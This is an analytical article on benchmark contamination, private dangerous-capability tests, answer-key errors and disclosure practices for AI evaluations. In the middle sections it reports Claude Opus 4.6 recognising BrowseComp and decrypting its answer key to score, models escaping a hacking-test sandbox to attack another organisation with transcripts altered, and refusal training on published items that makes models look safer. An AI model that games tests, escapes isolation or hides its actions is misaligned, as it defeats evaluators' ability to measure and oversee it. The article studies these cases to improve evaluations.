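An older way to measure contamination is to write a new version of a public test and see whether models do worse on it. Zhang, Da and colleagues did this for GSM8k, a public set of school arithmetic problems. They had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, and checked that the two sets matched. Annotators asked to pick out the one new problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Annotators given 15 minutes also solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones.

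Some models nevertheless did up to 8% worse on the new problems, and several model families did worse in almost every version. Models that were more likely to generate the text of GSM8k also tended to have larger gaps, which points to memorisation. The leading models of the time showed almost no gap. Zhang, Da and colleagues suspect that these models may also have seen the public problems but could solve new ones of the same difficulty. If so, the absence of a gap shows that the score is about right, but not whether the test has leaked. GSM8k has since lost most of its value for another reason. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranked it 140th of 158 benchmarks, based on how well they separate models, how much room for improvement they leave and how widely they are used to test capable models.

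Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, made the method stricter. They call a fresh equivalent a "retro-holdout", because it serves as the held-out set that a benchmark's owner never kept. Theirs covers part of TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, and it had to pass four checks. Models from before TruthfulQA's release had to score about equally well on both sets, the questions had to be similar in meaning, and neither a trained classifier nor human readers could be able to tell the sets apart reliably.

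Haimes and colleagues then tested 20 models, some of which scored as much as 16 percentage points higher on the public questions. GPT-4's gap was 11.1 points. They conclude that developers will game tests without oversight. That goes beyond their evidence, because a public test can get into training data by accident. Their method would be hard to apply to a private pathogen test, since whoever wrote the new version would have to see the old one and write questions just as difficult and sensitive.

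### More dangerous or safer than it is

Contamination can raise or lower a model's score on a test of hazardous capabilities. Training on the answers raises it, so the model looks more dangerous than it is. This could have happened with SWE-bench Verified, which tests a skill that OpenAI treated as a risk. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that a model's ability to complete software tasks on its own was a key part of the company's "Medium" risk level for model autonomy. An inflated score on such a test can lead a company to add unnecessary safeguards. It can also lead people to dismiss high scores as contamination, even when they are real.

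Training a model to refuse or forget the listed items lowers its score, so the model looks safer than it is. Suppose the yeast test were about a dangerous virus, and a developer used the 200 shared items to train refusals. The model would decline those items but might still answer a question about the same failure in a different cell line. Unlearning carries a similar risk, though its effect can extend beyond the listed items. In the WMDP experiments, accuracy also fell on questions that Li and colleagues had kept private. On a refusal test, the warning sign is that a model refuses the published requests much more often than new ones, which a held-out set such as BioTIER's can reveal.

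The nearest measured example is TruthfulQA. A high score on it is reassuring, so the 16 points of inflation made a model look more truthful than it was. The mechanism was different, however, because nobody had trained the models to refuse or forget anything. The subject matter also differs, since TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions rather than knowledge of weapons.

False reassurance is the more serious of the two errors because it can lead a company to release a model without the protections it needs. A company close to a costly threshold also has some reason to welcome this error. But a company that sells a model to biologists may prefer a high score, so an outsider has to consider both motives.

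### Defences short of secrecy

The lightest defence is a canary string, a unique marker that an owner places in every test file. Developers can filter documents containing the marker out of their training data, and outsiders can check for contamination by asking a model to complete the marker. OpenAI recommends strict filtering of this kind. The defence depends on developers doing the filtering, and it fails when someone copies the questions into a forum post or slides without the marker. The completion test is also unreliable, because a model may have seen the marker on a page without the questions or learned the questions from an unmarked copy.

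Encryption gives stronger protection against crawlers. In February 2026, OpenAI also recommended password-protecting published test data. Eleven days later, Anthropic corrected Claude Opus 4.6's scores on OpenAI's BrowseComp, a test of 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find on the web. BrowseComp's designers had encrypted the answers but left the password in public code so that researchers could use the test.

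The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* retells Anthropic's account. After hundreds of failed searches, the model began to suspect that such an oddly specific question came from a test. It worked through a list of known benchmarks, identified BrowseComp, and found both the encryption method and the password. Its web tool could not read the encrypted file, so it found another copy on Hugging Face, a site where people share datasets, and wrote a program that decrypted every answer. In one task it checked the decrypted answer with an ordinary search, and in another submitted the answer directly. It tried the same strategy in 16 more tasks and failed, in some cases because a site required a login.

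Anthropic flagged 11 answers that several copies of the model, working as a team, had reached in unintended ways. When it blocked the leaks and reran those tasks, the model still got eight right, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. The model had broken no rule, since nobody had restricted its searches, but the encryption did not stop a model that could search the web and write code. An owner can fix this by keeping the password private, but that means keeping the file's contents secret.

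Testers can also cut the model off from the web, although this rules out tests such as ABC-Bench, in which web search is part of the task. Isolation can also fail. Angulo and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which models taking a hacking test escaped from their closed environment and broke into another organisation's systems. OpenAI, which ran the test with safety settings deliberately relaxed, first said that the models had reached an answer key, but independent investigators concluded that the attack had targeted the scoring system. They also found altered transcripts, so a tester who relied on them could have missed the breach. A single incident doesn't show how often this happens, but the risk is plainly greatest for tests of computer security.

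A licence that forbids training on a test protects it only from people who read the licence and comply, and a web crawler does neither. An owner who suspects a breach can seldom prove it, because outsiders cannot inspect the training data of most commercial models. A provider's guarantee not to train on the test is better, since it also covers the prompts that testers send. *M-GATE* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for translation and grammar, lists such guarantees among the proposed remedies, but its designers still keep their own test set private.

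Regularly replacing the items works well for ordinary tests but is expensive. Zhang, Da and colleagues had to commission 2,108 arithmetic problems to get the 1,205 usable ones in GSM1k, and questions that only a virologist can write cost far more. New items may also differ in difficulty from the old ones, which would make scores from different years hard to compare. Owners of ordinary tests can publish the items they retire. Zhang, Da and colleagues promised to release GSM1k by June 2025, or sooner if three independent open models reached 95%. The owner of a pathogen test cannot promise to release hazardous items, however old they are.

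Software can write new items more cheaply, for instance by changing the numbers in a template. Anyone who has the generator can produce as many practice questions as they want, and a generator published with its marking program is a ready-made training environment. For a hazardous task, publishing the generator would address contamination but make it easier to train models to do the task.

### What a held-out set can detect

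Withholding benchmark items blocks fewer routes to contamination than it seems to. Angulo and colleagues sort contamination into five types by the defence each one gets past.

| Type | How it could happen to the yeast test | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | A copy of the items, perhaps reworded, gets into the training data | Hold the items out |
| Derivative | The training data includes the case reports behind the items | Write items that combine several sources |
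| Temporal | An item asks for a prediction, but the training data already reports the result | Ask about results newer than the training data |
| Distributional | The model has seen so many similar questions that it follows the pattern | Change names, numbers and irrelevant details, and report how the score moves |
| Acquired | The model finds the answers during the test | Isolate the test and read the transcripts |

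They argue that a held-out set deals only with the direct type, which is slightly too strong, because a model also cannot find held-out items on the web if nobody has put them there. The point holds for the other three types. If the yeast group wrote all 300 items from the same case reports, a model that has memorised the reports will do equally well on the shared and held-out items, so comparing the two will not reveal the contamination.

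Few developers and researchers report enough for a reader to judge contamination. Two outside coders applied the scheme to system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports, and none of the 38 documents in the final analysis covered all five types. The coders often disagreed, especially about when the acquired type applies, so the percentages for each type are uncertain. Angulo and colleagues propose a short form to accompany each score. The form allows "unknown" as an answer, which is sensible because a tester often cannot know what is in a company's training data.

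A held-out set also has to be large. Suppose that a model gets 140 of the 200 shared yeast items right, or 70%, and 58 of the 100 held-out items, or 58%. The gap is 12 points. Its standard error, treating each set as a random sample of the questions that the group might have written, is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 200 + 0.58 × 0.42 / 100) ≈ 0.059,

or 5.9 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from roughly 0 to 24 points. The result is consistent with almost no contamination, and also with contamination that accounts for a third of the shared score.

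With sets of this size, the interval excludes zero only if the observed gap is at least about 12 points. The true gap would have to be about 17 points for the group to have an 80% chance of seeing that result. A held-out set this small would therefore miss effects like those in Singh's experiment, which were all under 11 points, more than half the time.

The margin of error on the 200 shared items limits the benefit of adding held-out items. Even with unlimited held-out items, the estimate of the gap would be uncertain by about 6 points either way. The group would need about 1,400 items in each set, several times the size of VCT, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap.

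The calculation also assumes that the group chose the held-out items at random. An owner of a hazardous test may prefer to hold back the most sensitive items, which are probably harder, and then even an uncontaminated model will show a gap. The group can estimate the effect of difficulty by running a model that cannot have seen the items, as Zhang, Da and colleagues and Haimes and colleagues both did with older models. If a model trained before the group wrote the test scores 50% on the shared items and 40% on the held-out ones, most of the 12-point gap probably comes from difficulty. At the usual 5% significance level, about one in 20 uncontaminated models will also show a significant gap by chance.

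If the gap ran the other way, with the model scoring 58% on the shared items and 70% on the held-out ones, the group should suspect that a developer had trained it to refuse or forget the shared items. In either case the held-out score is the better guide to what the model can do, but with 100 items it is uncertain by about 10 points either way. If a company had set its threshold at 60%, a held-out score of 58% would not show whether the model was above or below it.

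The held-out items also become less useful the more they are used. Each test of a commercial model sends them to its provider, and repeated scoring can reveal something about the answers even when the items stay private. The group could save some of the 100 items for a later check, as Zhang, Da and colleagues did with their spare problems, but each item saved makes the current comparison less precise.

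## What is lost when a benchmark cannot be inspected

If attackers and model developers cannot see a benchmark, readers usually cannot check it either. They cannot check three things: whether running the test again gives the same score (reproducibility), whether the answers in the key are right (correctness), and whether the test measures the danger people infer from its score (validity). A test can have one of these without the others. For example, everyone who reruns a test with wrong answers in its key will reproduce the same error, and a test with a perfect key may still ask for nothing that an attacker needs.

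| What readers want to check | Artifacts they need | What an owner can usually publish without risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Questions, harness with its settings, answer key or item rubrics | Model version, settings, number of attempts |
| Correctness | Questions together with the key or item rubrics, and transcripts for open-ended answers | How many items specialists rechecked and how many were wrong |
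| Validity | A representative sample of questions with their rubrics, and the human baselines | Item format, one redacted example, who the human experts were |

### Rerunning the test

Changing the format of a benchmark's questions can change how models compare. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a case involving VCT. For its report on o3, OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct option per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the earlier o1. SecureBio later ran both models in the format it recommends, where the model has to find all the correct options, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. Readers of OpenAI's report could easily have concluded that the newer model was no better at virology. SecureBio published its recommendation after the report came out, so OpenAI had not ignored it.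 But only someone who had the questions could have discovered that the format hid a difference between the models.

Even when a benchmark's questions are public, others may not be able to rerun the test properly. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They checked whether the results came with a few basic settings, such as the prompt template, the maximum answer length and the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, the developers gave none of the settings and the outside parties gave 16.6% of them.

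Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. When several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than Reuel and colleagues' 5% threshold in about half of cases.

The collection covers benchmarks of all kinds, so fear of information hazards can explain little of the failure to publish test settings. The owner of a private test can publish settings such as the model's sampling temperature without revealing anything about a pathogen, and would already be doing more than most. Nobody else can use those settings without the questions, though, and even an outsider with every file may lack the version of the model that the developer tested.

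### Checking the answers

The best evidence on wrong answer keys comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a public set of 2,500 expert-level questions in more than a hundred subjects. As with VCT, only specialists can check its chemistry and biology questions, though it is not a hazardous benchmark because its rules excluded anything related to weapons of mass destruction. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that contributors first tried each question on leading models and could submit it only if the models failed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 submissions, which people with graduate degrees then reviewed. The organisers did not expect these reviewers to verify every solution in full.

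In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI agents for science, published an audit of the 321 chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam that had no images. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse used its own literature-searching agent together with independent experts. Peer-reviewed papers contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% or so depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* gives the share of contradicted answers more exactly in its title and reports that FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

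The benchmark's makers replied with lower figures. They had students from leading American universities solve two samples of 200 questions, corrected the set between the rounds, and estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers. For a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, the figure was about 18%. They attribute much of the remaining gap to method. If one dissenting reviewer is enough to count a question as faulty, their 18% becomes 25%, which is close to FutureHouse's result. They also argue that a lone reviewer can miss a decisive old paper, and that some answers come from hands-on experiments that nobody has written up.

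This is a fair defence of some of the questions. An answer that contradicts the literature may still be right, and FutureHouse had an interest in showing what its agent could do. But 18% of the 321 questions is about 58. If specialists cannot agree on an answer even after discussing it, the question is poorly suited to marking a model, regardless of who is right.

Ríos attributes the errors to how the makers selected questions, which is plausible. Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong answer in the key, and models get 80% of the sound ones right. Dropping every question on which models match the key leaves 190 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, so the share with a wrong key rises from 5% to about 21%. Owners of private tests who keep only the questions that models fail will have the same problem.

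Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba later checked all 2,500 questions for *HLE-Verified* (2026). They accepted 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some repairs only fixed notation or the worked solution, so it doesn't follow that most of the original answers were wrong. After the repairs, the accuracy of the seven models in the main results rose by 7.8 to 11.5 percentage points, and by 30 to 40 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. Part of that gain may be circular, because the team used leading models to help find and repair the faults, and the new answer key may therefore favour answers that models tend to give.

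### Finding errors when the test is private

FutureHouse and Alibaba could do this work because the questions and answers were public. Humanity's Last Exam also has held-out questions, and its makers describe a later batch of these as similar in difficulty and quality to the original set. If so, that batch presumably started with a similar share of faults. The makers may have corrected them since, but outsiders cannot check.

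A benchmark's owner can check it for errors without publishing it. For *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), mathematicians wrote questions for a workshop, and every contributor could see all the questions, solutions and model answers. The contributors discussed them and, as a result, fixed some major errors as well as minor ones. A language model then reviewed each question, and the original writers rechecked those that no model had solved. Virologists could check a pathogen test in the same way, showing the items only to people who had written some of them.

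Another clue is models' confidence, which Zhai and colleagues found was strongly associated with errors in the question or the key. For *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected version of a test about long documents, the editors rechecked the questions that one system had answered confidently but received no marks for. This method is efficient, but it cannot give the overall error rate because the editors looked only where they expected errors. In roughly 95 further cases, a capable system disagreed with the key but the editors could not prove the key wrong.

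Checking only the questions a model fails is also one-sided. It can find errors in the answer key that make the model look weaker than it is, but it misses errors that match the model's own mistakes, because those answers are marked correct. On a test of dangerous capabilities, these corrections will almost always raise the score.

Rechecking a random sample of items avoids the bias. Suppose that the 300-item troubleshooting test were entirely private, and that specialists rechecked 60 items chosen at random and found nine wrong answers. The estimated error rate would be 15%, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 23%. Readers would learn much more from this estimate, though imprecise, than from a statement that experts had reviewed the test, and publishing it would reveal nothing about the items. Experience with Humanity's Last Exam suggests using several specialists per item and giving the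 item's author a chance to reply. Readers would still have to trust the owner about the result unless the specialists came from outside and put their names to it.

### Judging what the test measures

Readers can dispute a test's validity only if they know roughly what its questions are like. In ProtocolQA, a FutureHouse test whose results AI companies often report, models look for errors that the designers planted in published laboratory protocols. Ho and Berg doubt that planted errors resemble real ones and point out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. Readers can judge these objections because FutureHouse explained how it made the questions.

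Ho and Berg found that when tests were private, they could do little more than take the companies' word. Even the scale could be unclear, as in the Claude Opus 4 trial for which Anthropic left out the range of scores. People with only the internet scored 25% in that trial, and the threshold for significant extra risk was five times that, or 125%, which is possible only if scores can exceed 100%.

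Reed and colleagues use a private test from the same report, "Bioweapons knowledge questions", as a case study. Anthropic describes the test in no more than about a page, saying that its 33 questions cover biological weapons and specific steps in making them. Readers cannot tell whether the model had to recall facts or make a plan, or how detailed its answers had to be, so they cannot tell what a high score would mean. A model that can recall 33 published facts offers an attacker little more than a search engine does, but one that can plan around obstacles might do part of an adviser's job.

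With only 33 questions, the score is also imprecise. Each question is worth three percentage points, and a score of 70% would be uncertain by about 16 points either way. If specialists disputed the benchmark's answers as often as they disputed the biology and chemistry answers in Humanity's Last Exam, about six of the 33 would be in doubt.

Anthropic's decision may still have been right. It used its evaluations as a reason to add protections to Claude Opus 4, and Ho and Berg thought this was largely justified because nobody could rule the danger out. They also credit Anthropic with the most thorough reporting of the eight companies they reviewed. However, the same page of description would be a poor basis for removing protections.

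### The STREAM reporting standard

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out what a company should tell readers about a chemical or biological benchmark, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

- how the test relates to a particular threat
- how its designers built and marked it
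- how the testers got the model to perform at its best, which the field calls elicitation
- how the model scored, and how certain the score is
- how human experts or another point of comparison scored
- what the company concluded, and what would have changed its mind

Most criteria have a minimum for half credit and a stricter version for full credit. For thresholds, the minimum is to say whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability. Full credit requires the actual score ranges, the reasons for them, and whether the company set them before it ran the test.

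Instead of publishing sensitive details, companies can show them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and include that party's confirmation in the report. McCaslin and colleagues grade only the reporting, so a company can do well on STREAM with a bad test as long as readers can see that it is bad. They also accept that even a very detailed report may not be enough to replicate the results.

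The standard asks for at least one example question with a sample answer, and it allows heavy redaction. An invented example might read: "After [step removed], the [virus removed] sample shows no growth, although the control does. Name the most likely cause and the next check to make." An attacker learns almost nothing from this, but a biologist can see that the test is about diagnosis and that the answer is open-ended and has two parts, which is more than readers know about the 33 questions. The example in STREAM also gives the approximate length of the deleted passages, places the question at the 54th percentile for difficulty and calls its level of technical detail typical. Without a statement of how representative the example is, a company could choose its most impressive question.

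Contamination is a weak objection to publishing a single example, because the owner can leave that item out of later scoring. Information hazard is a stronger objection, because in some areas even the form of a question may suggest an approach. In those cases, the owner can choose a different typical item or redact more. One example can help readers judge a benchmark's validity, but they can't use it to rerun the test or estimate its error rate.

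Reed and colleagues then compared three company reports from spring 2025 with the standard: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as one set for human marking and another for automatic marking, so the researchers counted 23. For 16 of these, at least one report met the criterion at least partly for some test, and for eight of the 16, at least one report met it fully. No report met any of the other seven, even partly.

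Descriptions of individual tests scored lower than this combined total. In the o3 report, the description of ProtocolQA at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, and the description of a set of long biorisk questions met 8 of 22. The best-described test in the Claude Opus 4 report met 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. The Gemini report also left out human experts' scores. Reed and colleagues added them and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and roughly matched them on the other three, though the experts had taken a harder version of VCT.

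No report met the criteria for example questions, full details of elicitation, or a statement of what evidence would have led to a different conclusion. Companies may have good reasons for withholding the questions, and details of elicitation could help attackers or competitors. But a company can say what evidence would have changed its conclusion without revealing any questions. This supports Ho and Berg's view that information hazards do not explain everything companies leave out.

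The comparison covers only three reports, all older than the standard, and Reed and colleagues chose them partly because they were unusually detailed. McCaslin and Righetti also helped write STREAM, so they were applying their own criteria, although they sent their judgements to the companies for comment. They had the impression that reports were getting more detailed over time. The numbers reflect good reporting in 2025 and are a poor guide to what companies publish now.

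### Publishing too much

Some benchmark owners share too freely. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews 13 collections of prompts that researchers use to test whether models refuse to write malicious software. The collections range from 100 to 12,662 prompts. All were open to everyone from their first release, with no need to apply for access, and none had a policy for taking down harmful material. Several contain working malware, or jailbreak templates (wordings that get models to drop their refusals) with success rates above 60%.

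Most of the prompts probably do no harm. A request for a program that records keystrokes does not explain how to write one. The working code and tested templates could do harm, but their owners could have withheld those and published the plain requests. Young and Moody found no collection with gated access partly because they looked for collections that researchers had released or at least described in detail. Their search would seldom have found prompts that a group kept to itself. They also disclose that they run a collection with gated access, which they offer as a model, so they have a stake in the matter.

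Publishing these tests had not made them reliable. None of the 13 releases reported how often independent annotators agreed on whether a response was a refusal, and where a language model graded the responses, readers had little evidence that people would have graded them the same way. Publication lets others check a test but doesn't ensure that they will, and some owners in this field have accepted the risk of publishing without getting much of the benefit.

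### Whether a trusted body's score is enough

Some people would have a trusted body run the private test and publish only the total, and there is a good case for this. Ho and Berg would trust outsiders such as SecureBio or the UK AI Security Institute more than companies, which they argue have an incentive to test or report too little. An outside body can also give rival companies' models the same test under the same settings, which companies rarely do with their own private tests. Hardly anyone who reads a score would recheck the answers even if they were published.

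The results from Humanity's Last Exam support part of this case. When Zhai and colleagues repaired the test, the seven models stayed in the same order, except that the repairs broke a tie at 30%. Faults in an answer key tend to affect all models similarly, so total scores from a flawed test can still show which model is stronger.

Thresholds are different because they depend on the level of the score. Suppose that 15% of the answers in a key are wrong and that a model never gets the mark on those questions. A model that knows 80% of the material will score 68%. If the company has set its threshold at 75%, the model will pass as safe, and the total score will not reveal the errors in the key. Trusting the testers does not help much. Humanity's Last Exam had nearly 1,000 expert contributors and two rounds of review, and nobody involved had any apparent reason to mislead, but outsiders still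 found errors that the reviews had missed. OpenAI also later found serious faults in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped to produce.

A trusted body also cannot establish that its own test is valid by vouching for it. Specialists disagree about whether answering troubleshooting questions predicts success in a laboratory, and they cannot debate a test whose content they do not know. A total score from a competent and independent body is still good evidence that one model is stronger than another, or that models are improving. But to support a claim that a model is above or below a dangerous level, the body should also publish the settings, the human baseline, a redacted example and the error rate from a random recheck by outside specialists. If it cannot, the alternative is to limit the claims that the score may be used to support.

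## Responsible disclosure: what is told to whom, and when

An evaluator who keeps a test private can still share its results, in full with some people and in outline with others. Responsible disclosure means giving findings or materials first to those who can reduce the harm, and only later or in part to the public. The practice comes from software security, where it is also called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program reports it privately to the program's maker, who gets a fixed time to repair it, often 90 days. The researcher then publishes the details, usually even if the repair isn't ready. Users then know to update, and other programmers can learn from the mistake. The deadline keeps the maker from ignoring the report while attackers find the same flaw.

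### Where the comparison with software breaks down

This sequence works when one maker can repair a flaw and users install the repair. Benchmark findings often don't fit it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) points out that a benchmark publicly compares systems instead of reporting a single defect. Suppose a test of pathogen work ranks 12 models from nine companies. No single company can repair the ranking, and if the benchmark's owner tells one company early, that company can prepare its reply or its next model before its rivals know there is a result.

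A private report can also spoil the test. A software maker receives everything it needs to reproduce a flaw, but an AI developer that receives the failed questions can train on them and raise its score without removing the weakness. Evaluators disagree about how much to share. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation department (ISED), distinguishes the public from trusted bodies such as governments and from developers, who may need detailed findings that include vulnerabilities. Maple and colleagues would tell developers how the model generally fails and which safety property is affected, but protect the test items. SecureBio gives firms overall statistics but not the solutions or scoring information for its private tests.

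When a model seldom refuses a certain kind of hazardous request, the benchmark's owner should usually describe that kind of request to the developer without sharing the test items. The developer can write its own examples to fix the problem, and the owner can use the unseen items to test whether the fix works beyond those examples. If the failure depends on one odd wording, a general description may not be enough to reproduce it. In that case, the owner can share one test item and exclude it from later scoring.

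The developer of an open-weight model can release a safer version but cannot patch the copies people have already downloaded, and an attacker will keep the old one. Giving the developer 90 days' notice before publication therefore achieves little. The delay may still help others, such as a company that hosts the model or a DNA manufacturer that can improve its screening, so the developer may not be the right one to tell first.

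A developer may be unable to repair a dangerous capability even when it controls every copy of the model. Unlike a software flaw, the capability can also be useful, as when vaccine researchers need a model to diagnose a failed virus culture. The developer can train the model to refuse some requests, filter conversations and vet users, but these measures leave the capability in place. Unlearning can remove useful knowledge too, as it did in the WMDP experiments. AI developers can therefore often report only that misuse has become harder, whereas software makers can usually report that a flaw is gone.

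### The H5N1 influenza papers

In 2011, biologists faced the question of whether to share sensitive details only with those who needed them. Two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for flu transmission in people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person.

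According to Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the groups had already submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature* when American officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review them. The board, which had no legal power over publication, recommended that the journals publish the papers without the details that would allow direct misuse. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, the board's chair explained that it did not mean to keep the information from people with a legitimate need for it. So everyone would learn the conclusions, and a smaller group would also get the methods.

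Nobody found a way to get the methods to that smaller group. Ken Berns, a member of the board, says in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international mechanism for sending out the details and that "no agency was willing to take it on". Such an agency would have had to decide who qualified in dozens of countries and answer for any leak. Controlling research through secrecy could also undermine cooperation under the treaty that bans biological weapons. In February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries met at the World Health Organization and called for full publication. National export controls, which can restrict the spread of information, further complicated publishing, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*.

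The board met again on March 29 and 30 to consider revised papers. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a vote of 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on May 2, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

People disagreed about why the board had changed its mind. *One Study, Two Paths* attributes the change to new information that persuaded members the research was less dangerous than it first seemed, and partly to the failure of redaction. Michael Osterholm, one of the six who voted against Fouchier's paper, charged in a leaked letter that officials had picked the agenda and speakers to bring about a reversal. CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* reports his charge. It adds that the board, though it recommended publishing the paper in full, still wanted certain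 further information kept out because someone could misuse it directly.

The practical lesson for a benchmark's owner is to set up the private channel before relying on it. Someone has to hold the files, check applicants, know which export laws apply and pay for the work. The case also shows the problem with deciding late. Fouchier had announced the result at a conference before the board made its recommendation, so any redaction would have covered an experiment that people around the world were already discussing. American policy later moved the decision to an earlier stage. Under a policy from March 2012, funding agencies review the risks of such research when scientists propose it, and Epstein notes that this policy would have applied to the H5N1 work. A 2013 framework for funding H5N1 research went further and required that scientists expect to share the information broadly. Before commissioning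 a question, a benchmark's owner can likewise ask who will ever be allowed to read it.

Other features of the flu case do not apply to benchmarks. Scientists all over the world wanted the flu papers in large part for their methods. A benchmark's main finding is a score, which the owner can publish without the questions, and only some evaluators and specialists need the answer key. Controlled sharing should therefore be easier for a benchmark. The flu researchers also had no reason to fear contamination, since publishing research on a virus does not change how it behaves. The case provides no evidence on whether redaction would have kept the methods from attackers, because the board gave up the idea before anyone tried it.

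### Release rules for each part

The benchmark that the industry consortium MLCommons released in October 2026 tests how well models keep to their safeguards when someone uses a jailbreak. Maple and colleagues publish each system's overall grade, the results for each type of hazard and attack pooled across all eight systems, the scoring rubric, and the error rates of the automatic marking. Only authorised auditors and researchers can see the prompts, the code, the automatic marker's internal settings and the full records for each system. Because they could not take back anything they published, Maple and colleagues judged the material by its worst realistic harm instead of its typical harm. They also hold back each system's results for individual hazards until they can give margins of error.

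The condition about margins of error, which came from a member organisation, follows from the same reasoning, since an owner cannot take back a false accusation either. The worst-case test is harder to apply, because a pessimistic reviewer can imagine a bad use for almost any detail. Consultation can correct for this. For example, specialists in child protection advised that results for individual systems on child sexual exploitation would help the organisations that respond to it, and MLCommons now expects to publish them in future releases. There has been little outside checking so far. Maple and colleagues mention only one review of the restricted material, in which a member organisation looked at how the attacks had been implemented.

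Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a more general scheme, a "disclosure ladder" with four levels. The last column of the table applies the ladder to a hypothetical test of an AI's ability to help with work on dangerous viruses.

| Level | What the owner releases | What might belong there |
|---|---|---|
| L0: public | Code, data, evaluation pipeline and total results | Scores, model settings, human averages and the general marking scale |
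| L1: public with redactions | Public material without the hazardous details, and a logged reason for the cuts | An example question without the name of the virus or the laboratory step |
| L2: controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted outsiders on agreed terms | Questions, answer key, item rubrics and transcripts |
| L3: delayed release | The existence of the restriction and the reason for it now, the material once the risk has fallen | An account of a failed safeguard that the developer is still repairing |

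In these terms, MLCommons uses L0 for its grades and L2 for its prompts. The scheme is useful because it makes an owner choose a level for each part and write down why. But L0, L1 and L2 determine who sees the material, while L3 determines when, so the four levels do not form a single scale. An answer key for a pathogen test may have to stay with vetted readers permanently, and an owner who put it at L3 would be promising a release that may never happen. An owner would do better to record the audience and the release date separately.

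Navaie compares the ladder to how drug companies publish trial protocols and data on side effects but not how to synthesise the drug. The comparison is apt, but this practice works for drugs partly because a regulator sees what the public does not. Most benchmarks have no regulator, so the value of controlled access depends on how much checking outsiders actually do, which may not be much. In a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. With a sample that small, the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as 28%, and Navaie alone coded the papers.

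### GPT-6.2 Astra from first access to public summary

SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra closely followed the software sequence. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to the unreleased model on October 26, 2026. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on October 30, including that the early variant did not refuse screening-evasion requests when the external filters were absent. It received updated launch candidates on November 6. To repair the lapse, OpenAI changed the safeguards but not the underlying model. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, OpenAI released the model on November 17, and SecureBio published its summary on December 2.

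The private report worked because the finding resembled a software flaw. It concerned one behaviour that OpenAI could change within days, and OpenAI controlled every copy of the model. The fix was worth making even though the external filters had blocked the requests all along, because attackers may get past such filters and OpenAI may switch them off for trusted customers. The model kept its ability to help evade screening, since OpenAI had repaired only a safeguard against the use of that ability.

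The retest showed that the repair worked on the benchmark tasks, but a variant that had learned to recognise only that style of request would also have refused them all. Only fresh tasks of the same kind can distinguish a general repair from a narrow one, which is a good reason for SecureBio's practice of withholding some tasks from every outside party.

The schedule also left time for a second round. The updated candidates came a week after the first findings, and the final report came a week after that. When SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 earlier in the year, it had access only from April 2 to April 9, so a fix that took a week would have arrived just as access ended.

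SecureBio's public summary appeared 37 days after the first access and 15 days after the release. The delay did little harm here, but if the fault had survived into the released model, customers would have used the model for two weeks before they could read SecureBio's own summary. Under SecureBio's rules, the developer sees the report before publication and may point out confidential business information for removal, but may not remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio also tells readers if a redaction materially affects the conclusions.

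### Who decides

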